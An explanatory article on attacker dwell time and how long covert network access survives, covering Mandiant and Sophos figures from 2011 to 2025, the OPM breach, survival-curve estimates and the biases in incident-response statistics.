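# Attacker dwell time and how long covert network access survives

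## What is dwell time, and when does covert access end?

In computer security, dwell time is the number of days between the first evidence of an intruder in a network and the detection of the intrusion. The intruder may be a criminal gang, a foreign intelligence service or an employee hired under a false name. Most published figures come from incident response, the investigation and clean-up of a breach, which victims often hire a specialist firm to do. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, one such firm owned by Google, gives a median dwell time of 14 days for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, though some intruders stayed hidden for more than a year.

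Dwell time is how long a defender takes to notice an intrusion. The intruder's access may last for less time than that or much longer.

### The course of an intrusion

An intrusion begins when an attacker exploits a flaw in internet-facing software, tricks someone into giving up a password, or takes over access from another criminal who has already broken in. Exploited flaws were the most common route in Mandiant's 2025 cases, at 32%, followed by deceptive phone calls at 11%.

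After entry, the intruder has a foothold, which is a compromised device, account or program they can use to return. Some footholds are much easier to detect than others. Many organisations monitor their ordinary computers with endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that collects data from each machine and alerts a security team to suspicious activity. EDR relies on a small program, the host agent, installed on every machine it covers. NIAP's *PP-Module for Endpoint Detection And Response (EDR)* (2026), a US government specification for such products, requires the agent to supply records of logins, newly started programs and newly created files, among other things. EDR gets none of these records from a machine that cannot run the agent.

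Edge devices, the equipment at a network's border, usually cannot run it. The three common kinds, covered in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security considerations for edge devices* (2025), are firewalls, which filter traffic; routers, which direct it; and VPN gateways, which let staff connect from outside through an encrypted tunnel. They make good footholds because anyone on the internet can reach them and few defenders can look inside them. In *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that state intruders get into networks, and stay there, through edge devices whose makers no longer issue fixes.

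An intruder's access is easy to lose at first. If it depends on code held only in a device's working memory, a restart ends it, and a stolen password stops working when its owner changes it. The intruder therefore tries to gain persistence, the ability to keep access through restarts, updates and password changes. This is close to the definition used by MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that maintains a catalogue of attackers' methods. In an example from the Canadian guidance, intruders used one flaw in a Cisco network device to create an account and a second to leave files in its flash storage, so that restarting it did not shut them out.

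After gaining a first foothold, an intruder spreads to other machines, gathering passwords and permissions on the way. Many intruders do this by "living off the land", using the network's own legitimate tools and accounts instead of malware. NSA's *Combatting Cyber Threat Actors Perpetrating Living Off the Land Intrusions* (2024) explains that this technique is hard to spot because the intruder brings no malicious code into the system. An intruder who logs in to a server with an administrator's password leaves much the same record as the administrator would.

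An intruder's purpose largely decides how long they want to stay. Criminals who encrypt a victim's files for ransom eventually have to announce themselves, and in 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases the victim learned of the breach from the attackers. Spies copy information and prefer that nobody ever finds out. Some states also appear to want access to systems they might later disrupt. Rob Joyce, then the NSA's director of cybersecurity, accused China of "holding civilian critical infrastructure at risk" in this way. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes a similar split in the 2025 cases, with criminal groups aiming for speed and espionage groups for extreme persistence.

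A victim may detect an intrusion through an EDR alert or an analyst's hunch, or may learn of it from someone else. Across all of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, victims first found the evidence themselves 52% of the time, heard from an outside party 34% of the time and heard from the attackers 14% of the time.

The last step is eviction, the removal of every foothold so that the intruder can no longer return. Eviction is separate from detection and often harder. A responder who closes one foothold too early warns the intruder, who can fall back on another that the responder has not found. In remarks that MeriTalk published, Jermaine Roebuck, CISA's associate director for threat hunting, told reporters that organisations had struggled for years with which steps to take, and in what order, to remove advanced adversaries. CISA released a planning tool in July 2025, and in *Eviction Strategies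 Tool Released* (2025) it called the lack of a clear understanding of how to evict intruders a critical gap. It had issued narrower guidance four years earlier, after Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into American networks in a campaign that involved SolarWinds Orion, a network-management program. In *CISA Releases Eviction Guidance to Help Organizations Remove Russian State-Sponsored Threats*, Goldstein (2021) acknowledged that some organisations would find the full procedure time-consuming or would need outside help.

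### Four clocks

An investigator could measure four durations in the same intrusion, and they can differ widely: dwell time, the time the intruder takes to reach the goal, the time from detection to eviction, and the working life of a single foothold.

An intruder enters an engineering firm's network through its VPN gateway on day 0. The intruder plants a program on a file server on day 2, copies the designs they were after on day 9, and sets up a spare account on day 20. On day 60 the firm replaces its ageing gateway as routine maintenance, without realising that this removes one of the intruder's footholds. On day 100 the EDR software on the file server raises an alert. The firm cleans the server on day 103 and believes the incident is over. On day 130 it finds and disables the spare account, which was the intruder's last way back in.

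| Clock | Starts | Stops | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to goal | Entry, day 0 | Intruder copies the designs, day 9 | 9 days |
| Working life of one foothold (the gateway) | Entry, day 0 | Firm replaces the gateway, day 60 | 60 days |
| Dwell time | Entry, day 0 | EDR alert, day 100 | 100 days |
| Detection to eviction | EDR alert, day 100 | Firm disables the last account, day 130 | 30 days |

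The intruder had access for 130 days, but none of the four clocks gives that figure. The program on the server worked for 101 days and the spare account for 110. Access lasted longer than either foothold because the two overlapped.

Even the 100-day figure assumes good records. Dwell time runs from the first *evidence* of the intruder, and Mandiant describes 90 days as the standard period for which organisations keep activity logs. If the firm followed that standard, its logs on day 100 would go back only to day 10, and an investigator with no other evidence would report a dwell time of 90 days or less.

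Firms also define dwell time differently, so their figures are not always comparable. *M-Trends 2024* (Kutscher, 2024) counts from compromise to detection, as most reports do. The security company Huntress, in *How to Reduce Dwell Time in Cybersecurity Before Ransomware Deploys*, adds the time the defender needs to shut the breach down, which would turn the 100 days in the example into 130.

Intruders tend to need less time to reach their goal than defenders need to detect them. Mandiant's red teams, testers whom organisations hire to attack them, needed five to seven days on average to achieve their objectives, Kutscher wrote in 2024. The median dwell time for real intrusions in 2023 was 10 days. Red teams have a set objective and work under contract, so their pace is only a rough guide to that of real intruders. Still, the comparison suggests that a defender with a typical dwell time often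 notices an intrusion after the damage is done.

### Access that ends unseen, and access that outlasts detection

If the gateway had been the intruder's only foothold, access would have ended on day 60, when a technician unplugged the old box, and the firm would never have known about the intrusion. Because nobody detected it, the intrusion would have no dwell time and would not appear in any statistics. Intruders can also lose access when someone replaces a server, changes a password or cancels an account for unrelated reasons.

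Cases where eviction fails are better documented because investigators eventually discover them. The clearest public example is the theft of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human-resources agency, which also held background investigations for security clearances. The dates come from a Krebs on Security (2016) summary of the House Oversight Committee's staff report, *The OPM Data Breach* (2016).

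The government's computer emergency team told OPM on 20 March 2014 that data was leaving its network. OPM chose to watch the intruder, whom the committee calls Hacker X1, to learn what X1 was after. On 7 May, while the agency was watching X1, a second intruder, X2, logged in with a contractor's credentials and installed a backdoor, a hidden way back in. X1 moved closer to the clearance files, and on 27 May the agency carried out an eviction that it called "the Big Bang". OPM was confident that the eviction had worked, but it had removed only X1. X2 copied the background investigations in July and August and personnel records in December, then began stealing fingerprint data on 26 March 2015. OPM found the first sign of X2 on 15 April 2015. According to CBS News, a contract employee had traced the flow of stolen data to an outside internet address.

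X1 was evicted 68 days after it was detected, but its dwell time is unknown because the committee could not establish exactly how and when the attackers first got in. X2 had a dwell time of 343 days, 323 of them after the Big Bang. The breach is widely attributed to hackers working with the Chinese government. If X1 and X2 served the same sponsor, that sponsor still had access more than a year after OPM first learned of a problem, and a count that stopped at the first detection would miss that entire year.

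### Survival curves and hazard rates

Two measures that medical statisticians use for patients and engineers use for machine parts can also describe how long access lasts across many intrusions. The survival curve, S(t), is the share of footholds or intrusions that last longer than a time t. It starts at 1 on the day of entry and never rises. The hazard rate, h, is the chance per unit of time that an intruder who still has access loses it.

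Take a hazard of 1% a day and 1,000 intruders with access. About 10 lose it on the first day, which leaves 990. On the second day the loss is 1% of 990, and so on, with each day's loss a little smaller because fewer remain. If the hazard stays constant and the steps become very short, this repeated subtraction gives the formula

S(t) = exp(−ht)

The median dwell time m determines the hazard h. Half of intrusions have ended by time m, so exp(−hm) = 1/2 and h = 0.693/m, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. Mandiant's median dwell time for espionage cases in 2025 was 122 days, which gives a hazard of about 0.57% a day and S(365) = exp(−2.07), or 0.126. On these assumptions, about one espionage intrusion in eight would still be running after a year.

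The result is rough for two reasons. The 122 days ended at detection, whereas access may end earlier or later, and the median includes only intrusions that somebody found. The constant hazard is also a simplification. Intruders who choose a poor hiding place lose it quickly, so the survivors are disproportionately those who chose well, and their average hazard falls over time. If half of all intrusions had a median life of 30 days and the other half a median of about 1,370 days, the median for the whole group would still be 122 days, but 42% of intrusions would survive a year instead of 13%. A median is therefore a poor guide to how long the longest intrusions last. In Mandiant's own cases, intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that intruders plant on appliances without EDR, had an average dwell time of 393 days, whereas a constant hazard with a median of 122 days implies an average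 of only 176.

Hazards from separate causes add up, so if detection removes 0.3% of surviving footholds a day and routine replacement of equipment removes another 0.2%, the total hazard is 0.5% a day. Spare footholds make access more likely to survive. If each of three footholds has an even chance of lasting a year, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one lasts is 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5%. Real footholds seldom fail independently, because an analyst who finds one looks for the rest, so the true figure lies between 50% and 87.5%.

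How long access needs to last depends on what the intruder wants. A spy needs it only while there is something to collect, but a state that threatens future sabotage, whether of a power grid or a rival's AI data centres, needs access that will still work on a day it cannot know in advance.

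## How has median dwell time changed since 2011, and why?

The global median dwell time in Mandiant's annual *M-Trends* report fell from 416 days in 2011 to 10 days in 2023, which Kutscher, a vice president at Mandiant, called "a big win for defenders". It has since risen to 14 days. Defenders probably deserve some credit for the fall, but the median covers only the intrusions that Mandiant investigates, and it also falls when more of those intrusions come from criminals who reveal themselves within days.

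### Mandiant's figures from 2011 to 2025

The table gives the median for each year except 2013.

| Year | Median dwell time (days) | Change from the figure above |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | |
| 2012 | 243 | −42% |
| 2014 | 205 | −16% |
| 2015 | 146 | −29% |
| 2016 | 99 | −32% |
| 2017 | 101 | +2% |
| 2018 | 78 | −23% |
| 2019 | 56 | −28% |
| 2020 | 24 | −57% |
| 2021 | 21 | −13% |
| 2022 | 16 | −24% |
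| 2023 | 10 | −38% |
| 2024 | 11 | +10% |
| 2025 | 14 | +27% |

The years are approximate. ITWeb reports that the 2017 figure covers October 2016 to September 2017. The 2020 figure also covers the twelve months to September. The 2021 figure covers fifteen months because Mandiant was switching to calendar years, which it now uses. The date of the 416-day figure is less certain. RSA Conference's *Under a Month! Organizations Are Detecting Threats Faster than Ever Before*, a post by the *M-Trends* team, dates it to the first report, in 2011. But Kutscher (2025), in *M-Trends 2025*, counted that year's report as the sixteenth, which puts the first in 2010. The 416 days may therefore describe intrusions from 2011 or slightly earlier.

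The median rose from 99 days in 2016 to 101 in 2017, according to Computer Weekly's *Average attacker dwell time nearly six months for EMEA, study shows* and ITWeb. The promotional text for the 2025 edition of *M-Trends*, in Washington Technology's *Mandiant M Trends Report*, is therefore wrong to call the later rise from 10 days to 11 the first since *M-Trends* began. Neither rise means much, since a median can easily move by a day or two by chance. The rise from 11 days to 14 in 2025 is the largest in the table, both in days and as a percentage.

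The median can also rise because investigators find more old intrusions, which is good for the victims. In 2017 the median for Europe, the Middle East and Africa reached 175 days. Bisson (2018) quotes Stuart McKenzie, a Mandiant vice president, who explained that investigators had uncovered more old intrusions that year, some of them active for several hundred days.

### What changed in 2025

Mandiant attributes the 2025 rise largely to espionage and to North Koreans who use false identities to get remote IT jobs at foreign companies and earn money for their government. Each kind of case had a median dwell time of 122 days. The IT workers may not need to break in, because the employer gives them an account.

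In 2025, Mandiant saw slightly fewer intrusions discovered within a week than in 2024, and more discovered between one week and six months after they began. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups it observed, up from 8%, while the share of financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) reports that the groups behind the longer cases tend to use tools already on the victim's systems and delete the traces they leave.

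Victims became better at noticing intrusions. In 2025 they found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43%, and the median dwell time in those cases was 9 days. CSO Online's *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026) gives a median of 25 days when someone else told the victim.

It is hard to tell whether that 25 days is an improvement. Help Net Security gives the equivalent figure for 2024 as 11 days, which would mean that these cases took more than twice as long to come to light in 2025. Kutscher's figures for 2024 were 26 days when an outside organisation told the victim and 5 days when the attackers did, and the 11 days probably combines the two. Mandiant grouped both kinds of notification together for 2023, when it counted 54% of cases as external and 46% as internal.

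A rough calculation suggests that the 25-day median for 2025 also combines notices from outside organisations with notices from attackers. The calculation assumes that dwell times in each group follow an exponential survival curve. If the 52% of cases that victims discovered themselves have a median of 9 days and the other 48% have a median of 25, the overall median is 14 days, which matches Mandiant's figure. If the 25 days applies only to notices from outside organisations, and attackers' notices still have a median of 5 days, the overall median is 11. Real dwell times may not follow this curve, so the calculation is only a hint. If it is right, the rise in 2025 came entirely from cases that victims did not discover themselves.

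### How the mix of cases moves the median

The overall median can change a great deal even if no type of intrusion becomes easier or harder to detect. Suppose a firm investigates only espionage cases, with a median dwell time of 200 days, and criminal cases, with a median of 5 days. Both follow the exponential curve. If w is the share of espionage cases, the share of all intrusions still undetected after t days is

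S(t) = w × 2^(−t/200) + (1 − w) × 2^(−t/5)

The overall median is the value of t at which S(t) equals one half. When espionage makes up 80% of cases, defenders have found practically all the criminals by the median, so the second term is close to zero. That leaves 0.8 × 2^(−t/200) = 0.5, so t is about 136 days. When espionage makes up 16% of cases, most cases are criminal and the median is about 6.5 days. At that point about 98% of the spies and 41% of the criminals are still undetected, and 0.16 × 0.98 + 0.84 × 0.41 is almost one half.

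| Espionage share of cases | Overall median (days) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 136 |
| 60% | 53 |
| 50% | 20 |
| 40% | 12 |
| 30% | 9 |
| 16% | 6.5 |

The overall median falls by 95% from the first row to the last, even though neither spies nor criminals become easier to catch. Most of the fall happens before criminals become the majority. The 80% starting point is invented, and the 16% comes from Mandiant's count of espionage groups in 2025, so it is a share of groups rather than cases.

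Once criminals make up most cases, the median also depends very little on how long spies stay hidden. If the spies in the last row stayed hidden ten times longer, with a median of 2,000 days, the overall median would rise by less than two hours, while the average would rise from 52 days to 468. Firms have a good reason to prefer the median, since a single extreme case cannot distort it, but this also means it can hide a large change in a minority of cases.

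The same method can be used to check Mandiant's explanation for 2025. If 8% of its 2024 cases had a median of 122 days and the rest had a median of just under 10, the overall median would be the reported 11 days. Raising the long-running share to 16%, in line with the rise in espionage groups, brings the overall median to 12.4 days. Reaching 14 would take a share of about 23%. The North Korean workers could account for the difference, since their cases last as long as espionage cases. Mandiant's explanation is therefore plausible, but a doubling of espionage cases would not be enough by itself.

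### Why Sophos reports only three days

Sophos, a British security company, reports a much shorter median dwell time than Mandiant. *Nowhere, man* (2026), its latest Active Adversary report, gives a median of three days across 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025.

Sophos gets its cases from two services. Its incident-response team investigates after a customer asks for help, and these cases had a median dwell time of 5 days. Its managed detection and response service watches customers' networks continuously, and the serious incidents it handled had a median of 2 days. The monitoring service supplied 69% of the cases, so it largely determines the overall median.

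But monitoring explains only a small part of the gap with Mandiant, because the median for the incident-response cases was only 6 days even without the ransomware cases, still well below 14. The rest probably comes from differences in victims and attackers. Of the organisations in the Sophos data, 84% had fewer than 1,000 employees and 56% had 250 or fewer. Manufacturers were the largest group, at about 20%. The attacks Sophos describes are mostly ransomware, data theft and email fraud. Mandiant bases its figures on what it calls targeted attacks, and its most common clients in 2025 were high-tech and financial companies, which are more likely than a small manufacturer to interest a foreign intelligence service.

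Sophos also excluded cases that its investigators could not clarify sufficiently. This makes the remaining data more reliable, but it may remove some older intrusions, whose beginnings are harder to reconstruct.

The Sophos median has changed with the mix of cases. Sophos' *Adversaries spend more than 250 hours undetected in target networks on average* (2021) gave a median of 11 days for 2020, when Sophos drew on 81 incident investigations and ransomware featured in 81% of incidents. In the report on 2024, the median fell from four days to two, which SecurityBrief UK attributed to Sophos adding cases from its monitoring service. The incident-response cases alone had a median of 7 days that year, according to Black Hat MEA's *Detection at dusk* (2025).

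In 2025 the overall median rose from two days to three, while the median for incident-response cases fell from seven days to five. The company's press release (Sophos, 2026) said that dwell time had "declined to three days". The incident-response median did decline, but the three-day figure is the overall median, which rose.

The median at Unit 42, the incident-response arm of Palo Alto Networks, also fell, from 26.5 days in 2021 to 13 in 2023 and 7 in 2024, according to Black Hat MEA. All three firms' medians fell over the first half of the decade, but the gap between Mandiant's 14 days and Sophos's three reflects differences in the two firms' customers more than in the quality of their defences.

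### Why the median fell

Ransomware, which attackers have to announce to be paid, is the best-documented cause of the decline. In 2020, the year of the sharpest fall, the median was 5 days for ransomware cases and 45 days for all others, according to SecurityWeek. SoS-VO's *Global Attacker Dwell Time Drops to Just 24 Days* reports that Mandiant's researchers called the surge in ransomware investigations the major factor behind the growing share of short cases.

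The growth of ransomware can explain only part of the 32-day fall in the overall median, from 56 days in 2019 to 24 in 2020. Without the ransomware cases, the 2020 median would have been 45 days. The 2019 median also included some ransomware cases and would presumably have been higher than 56 days without them. So the median for other cases fell by at least 11 days, and the growth of ransomware can account for at most 21 of the 32.

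Ransomware explains even less of the decline since 2020. CSO Online reports that it made up 13% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. Even if all of those cases were in the half discovered fastest, removing them would raise the 2025 median only to about 17 days, again assuming an exponential distribution. Extortion, which sometimes involves stealing data without encrypting anything, featured in 23% of cases. Even if none of these overlapped with the ransomware cases and all were also in the faster half, removing both groups would raise the median only to about 23 days. The median without ransomware was 45 days in 2020, so something else must have shortened dwell times over the next five years.

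Criminals have also become faster, which shortens dwell time in attacks that end in a ransom note even if defenders do nothing differently. Some gangs specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to a second group, which steals data or deploys ransomware. Kutscher reports that in Mandiant's cases the median time between break-in and handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Sophos found that attackers now typically take 3.4 hours to go after Active Directory, the system that controls accounts and permissions in many Windows networks, down from 11 hours a year earlier. TechTarget's *News brief* puts the average breakout time, the interval before an intruder moves from the first compromised machine to others, at 29 minutes in 2025. According to Columbus (2026), in *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete*, the security company CrowdStrike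 is moving away from that measure because AI agents are outpacing it.

Faster break-ins and handovers save attackers hours, but the median has fallen by weeks, so they cannot be the main reason for the drop. The time criminals need to complete the whole attack matters more. In the Sophos cases, attackers typically copied data out of the network about 79 hours after the attack began, and detection followed less than two hours later. This suggests that defenders often notice an attack only when the theft is under way or complete. If so, the median dwell time in criminal cases partly measures how long criminals take to achieve their goal.

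Better monitoring is one explanation for the fall in median dwell time, and the evidence for it is strongest in the early years. According to RSA Conference's post, outsiders accounted for 94% of detections in the first *M-Trends* report and about 65% over the next three years. In that period, as organisations began to find more intruders themselves, the median fell from 416 days to about 200.

Since 2020, however, median dwell time has fallen much less for intrusions that victims found themselves than it has overall. For these cases it was 12 days in 2020, 10 in 2024 and 9 in 2025. The share of intrusions that victims found themselves fell from 59% in 2020 to 37% in 2022, then rose to 52% in 2025. When someone else told the victim, the median fell much further, from 73 days in 2020 to 26 in 2024, even with notices from the attackers themselves excluded from the 2024 figure. Much of the recent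 improvement therefore seems to come from outsiders, such as police forces and security companies, warning victims sooner.

Sophos data provide some evidence that continuous monitoring shortens dwell time. In 2024, the median for cases without ransomware was 11.5 days when customers called in the incident-response team and one day when the monitoring service was already in place. For ransomware the difference was small, 4 days against 3, as one would expect if ransomware attackers reveal themselves anyway. The true effect of monitoring is probably smaller than the gap between 11.5 days and one day suggests. Customers who pay for monitoring may differ from those who do not, and monitoring adds short cases to the data by catching small incidents that might otherwise never have been investigated.

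Changes in Mandiant's mix of clients also affect the median, but it is hard to say by how much. High-tech companies made up 10.6% of its investigations in 2024 and 17% in 2025, while the financial sector's share fell from 17.4% to 14.6%, according to Kutscher and to Infosecurity Magazine's *High-Tech Sector Overtakes Finance as Top Target for Cyber-Attacks, Mandiant Reports* (2026). Location can matter too. In 2017 the median was 175 days in Europe, the Middle East and Africa and 75.5 days in the Americas, so more work in one region would have moved the global median even if detection had not changed anywhere. Because regions can differ this much in a single year, it is risky to read much into a change of a few days in the global median.

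However, the change in mix cannot explain the whole fall since 2011. The median of several groups combined can never be higher than the median of the slowest group, so an overall median of 416 days means that at least one large group of Mandiant's early cases had a median of 416 days or more. In 2025 the median for espionage was 122 days. Some espionage cases, such as those that involve BRICKSTORM, still run much longer, but the typical espionage case discovered now is found much sooner than the typical case of 2011. Either defenders have become better at catching spies, or investigators now see less of how each intrusion began because the logs from its first months are gone.

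## What do incident-response figures fail to count?

Mandiant and Sophos count an intrusion in their statistics only if somebody notices it, somebody calls in the firm, and enough records survive to date its beginning. This lowers their dwell-time figures, because unnoticed intrusions probably last longer than most and missing records make long intrusions look shorter than they were. But victims may clean up small break-ins without calling a firm, and searches for one known campaign mostly find intrusions that have already lasted a long time, both of which raise the figures.

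### Intrusions that nobody finds

No published series estimates how many intrusions go undetected. Mandiant's median dwell time of 122 days for espionage in 2025 therefore leaves out an unknown number of spies who left with what they wanted or lost access before anyone noticed them.

The missing intrusions matter because intruders who are hard to detect also tend to stay longer. Suppose half of all intruders are careless and half are careful, and each has a 0.1% chance a day of losing access by accident. Defenders detect careless intruders at 1% a day and careful ones at 0.01% a day, and detection ends the access. Defenders then find ten in eleven of the careless intruders but only one in eleven of the careful ones.

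| | Intrusions that defenders find | All intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| Median duration | 71 days | 164 days |
| Mean duration | 165 days | 500 days |

The rates are invented, and different rates would change the size of the gap but not its direction, as long as the intruders who last longest are also the hardest to detect.

*A Large-Scale Analysis of Attacker Activity in Compromised Enterprise Accounts* (Shah, Ho and colleagues, 2020) started with 989 business accounts that a security company had flagged as hijacked and the victims had confirmed. The researchers separated the intruder's logins from the owner's by comparing each login with the places and devices the owner had used in an earlier month. Of the 713 accounts with enough history for this, the method found no intruder logins in 60. The researchers examined ten of the 60 and found that in six the intruder had logged in only from places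 close to the owner's usual ones. The study's duration figures leave out intruders who blended in this well. The method also assumed that no intruder was active in the earlier month. If one was, their logins would have counted as the owner's normal behaviour.

Researchers can count what went undetected only if they have a complete list to check against, as they can for malicious files. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) describes a test in which the security company Damballa scanned more than 200,000 malware samples with a leading antivirus product over 180 days. At the end, 15% were still undetected. For networks, the only similar check comes from exercises in which hired testers know the date they started.

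The statistics also miss some intrusions that victims do find, because a company that cleans up a small break-in by itself never becomes an incident-response case. These break-ins are probably short, so leaving them out pushes the published dwell times up. The way investigators charge can also change which kinds of cases get counted. In its latest report, Sophos recorded a fourfold rise in attempted business email compromise, a type of fraud that often uses a hijacked work mailbox. It suspects the cause was a new service that lets customers hire its investigators by the hour.

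### When intrusions become more common

Firms usually group intrusions by the year of discovery. If the number of new intrusions rises every year, recent ones outnumber old ones, so short dwell times are overrepresented among each year's discoveries. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they measure delays between infections during a growing outbreak. Britton and Scalia Tomba (2018) give the mathematics for disease in *Estimation in emerging epidemics*, and it also applies to intrusions.

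Suppose the number of new intrusions grows at a continuous rate g, intruders lose access at a constant hazard h, and every loss of access is a discovery. For the intrusions found today:

number that began t years ago ∝ exp(−gt)

share of those that last t years and end today ∝ exp(−ht)

number found today after t years ∝ exp(−gt) × exp(−ht) = exp(−(h + g)t)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last line has the same form as the survival curve for a constant hazard, but with h + g in place of h. The dwell times of intrusions found this year therefore make intruders appear to lose access faster than they do.

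If the true mean is 3 years, h is 1/3, or 0.333 a year. Growth of 50% a year gives a g of 0.405, the natural logarithm of 1.5. Their sum is 0.739, so the measured mean is 1/0.739, or about 1.35 years. That is less than half the true mean, even if every individual dwell time is correct.

| Yearly change in new intrusions | Measured mean if the true mean is 3 years | Measured mean if the true mean is 30 days |
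|---|---|---|
| −10% | 4.4 years | 30.3 days |
| None | 3.0 years | 30.0 days |
| +20% | 1.9 years | 29.6 days |
| +50% | 1.35 years | 29.0 days |
| +100% | 0.97 years | 28.4 days |

Growth in the number of new intrusions hardly affects the figures for fast criminal attacks, since few new intrusions begin in the month such an attack lasts, but it greatly affects the figures for intrusions that last years. The bias reverses when the number of new intrusions falls.

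Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024) call this effect dynamical bias in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*. They use "right truncation" for a closely related problem that arises when researchers group cases by when they began. At the end of 2025, an analyst studying intrusions that began on 1 January 2024 can include only those discovered within two years. If the true mean dwell time were 3 years, about 49% of the intrusions would have been discovered by then, and their average dwell time would be 0.89 years. Both problems arise because nobody can count an intrusion before someone discovers it.

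Intrusions that are still hidden are missing from incident-response data altogether, which makes them harder to account for than unfinished cases in a medical trial. When a trial ends with some patients still alive, researchers know that those patients survived at least until then. Standard survival methods can use these observations, which statisticians call right-censored.

Charniga and colleagues recommend grouping cases by when they began, then correcting for the probability that each delay would have been short enough to observe by the cut-off date. The correction depends on the shape the analyst assumes for the survival curve. They also warn that their preferred method estimated the mean poorly in simulations with very fast growth and long delays, and long delays matter most for espionage.

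The growth rate is also uncertain. Avanzi, Tan and colleagues write in *On the Evolution of Data Breach Reporting Patterns and Frequency* that studies of breach frequency reach contradictory conclusions, which they attribute at least partly to inconsistent data collection and changing reporting patterns. UNSW BusinessThink's *Data breach reporting crisis* describes an analysis of notification records from eight US states in which larger breaches had longer reporting delays, so counts for the latest years are probably missing some of the largest breaches.

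Still, growth in new intrusions alone is unlikely to explain the long-term fall in dwell time. If the true median for espionage had stayed at 416 days, Mandiant's overall figure for 2011, new espionage intrusions would have had to more than quadruple every year for several years to bring the measured median down to 122 days.

### Logs that begin too late

When the records of an intrusion's first months are gone, the intrusion appears to start at the earliest surviving record. Kutscher warned in 2026 that logs kept for the standard 90 days leave organisations "completely blind" to how an intruder entered when dwell times approach 400 days, as they do with BRICKSTORM. Investigators have little other evidence in these cases because the affected appliances have very little storage and the malware stays in memory.

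Some firewalls keep much less than 90 days of logs. In its latest report, Sophos found that cases with logs missing because of short retention had doubled, largely because of firewalls that kept records for seven days by default and in some cases for only 24 hours. Intruders also disable or wipe logs. Sophos (2023) reported that logs were missing in nearly 42% of the cases it studied from January 2022 to mid-2023, and that attackers were responsible in 82% of those cases.

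Many published durations are minimums. If the oldest surviving log is 90 days old and already shows the intruder at work, the investigator knows only that the intrusion began at least 90 days ago. Epidemiologists call such a starting date left-censored. An average that treats 90 days as the full duration will be too low.

The effect can be large for espionage. If intrusions have a median dwell time of 122 days and a constant daily chance of detection, their mean dwell time is 176 days. If 90-day logs were the only evidence, about 60% of these intrusions would have a recorded dwell time of exactly 90 days, and the recorded mean would be about 70 days. Mandiant's investigators must have found evidence more than 90 days old in at least half of their espionage cases, because their median was 122 days. But some of the shorter cases may have lost their early records, so the true median could be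 higher.

Short logs have less effect on the overall median of 14 days, because a 400-day intrusion recorded as 90 days is still above it. The median would fall only if the evidence in many cases went back less than two weeks, as it might where the only source was a firewall that kept seven days of logs.

Investigators often don't know exactly when an attack began, even in recent cases. Sophos could include only 321 cases from January 2023 to October 2025 in a chart of the hours at which attacks begin, although its data set has 661 cases from the last twelve months of that period alone. A dwell time in days needs less precision, so presumably a larger share of cases has a usable one.

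Shah and colleagues measured the time between the intruder's first and last identifiable logins in 159 hijacked accounts. It was at least a day in 51% of them and at least a week in 37%. They describe these durations as lower bounds, since the intruder may have had access before the first of these logins or after the last. They also searched only the month before and the month after the first confirmed sign of compromise, so no account could show more than about two months of activity.

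### Searches that find mostly long intrusions

Once investigators can recognise the traces of a campaign, they can search many networks for them. The search finds the intruders present that day. An intrusion that lasts 1,000 days is far more likely to be under way on that day than one that lasts 30.

Suppose a campaign begins two intrusions every day, one that lasts 30 days and one that lasts 1,000. On the day of the sweep, 30 short intrusions and 1,000 long ones are under way. The long ones make up 97% of the intrusions the sweep can find, although they are only half of those that began. If the number of new intrusions were growing by 50% a year, the share would still be about 95%.

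The sweep also interrupts the intrusions it finds, on average halfway through. In this example the recorded dwell times average 486 days, close to the true average duration of 515, because the sweep overcounts long intrusions but records only part of their length. The distribution is still badly wrong. About 94% of the intrusions the sweep finds have already lasted more than 30 days, while only half of all the campaign's intrusions last that long.

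Mandiant's 393-day average for BRICKSTORM is open to this bias wherever defenders found the backdoor by searching for it instead of through an alert. Those long intrusions still happened, and many of them might never have been found without a search. But the average is a poor guide to how long the next BRICKSTORM intrusion will last.

### What public breach records add

Incident-response firms do not publish their full case files, so academic researchers have used public records instead. Farhang and Grossklags analysed the VERIS Community Database, a collection of 5,856 publicly disclosed incidents up to 2016. Of these, 1,795 involved hacking or malware, but only 150 had an exact time to discovery. Those 150 times ranged from 10 hours to six years, with a mean of 198 days.

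About 72% of the 150 incidents were discovered within the mean time of 198 days. If the daily chance of discovering an intruder who is still hidden were constant, the figure would be 63%. The gap is larger early on, with 23% discovered within 20 days, compared with the 10% that a constant chance would give. This fits the idea that poorly hidden intruders are caught early and the remaining ones are harder to find. The evidence is thin, though, because many of the times are rounded to whole weeks, months or years.

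The 150 incidents are also unlikely to be representative. Farhang and Grossklags excluded entries that gave only a unit, such as "hours", without a number. They list 34 incidents with a time to containment, and 16 of these give only a unit for the time to discovery, which in every case is days or shorter. The exclusion therefore probably removed mostly quick discoveries and raised the mean.

The six-year maximum has a problem too. The database dates that incident to October 2014, but the data end in 2016, less than six years later. Farhang and Grossklags think October 2014 is probably when the victim discovered the intrusion, not when it began, so the six years may be correct. Overall, they considered the timing data too poor for robust conclusions, and two other breach databases they checked had no timing data.

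A later study with many more cases, Xu and Nguyen's *Statistical Modeling of Data Breach Risks* (2022), collected 2,123 breach notices that organisations had filed with California's attorney general from 2012 to 2020. The median time to identify a breach was 20 days and the mean was 102. The longest was 3,140 days, for a breach at Dominion National that began as early as 2010 and affected 2.9 million patients. About 37% of the notices did not give the dates needed to calculate this time. Xu and Nguyen estimated the missing values with a model of how the time to identify a breach relates to the time to notify the people affected. This works only if the incomplete notices follow the same pattern as the complete ones.

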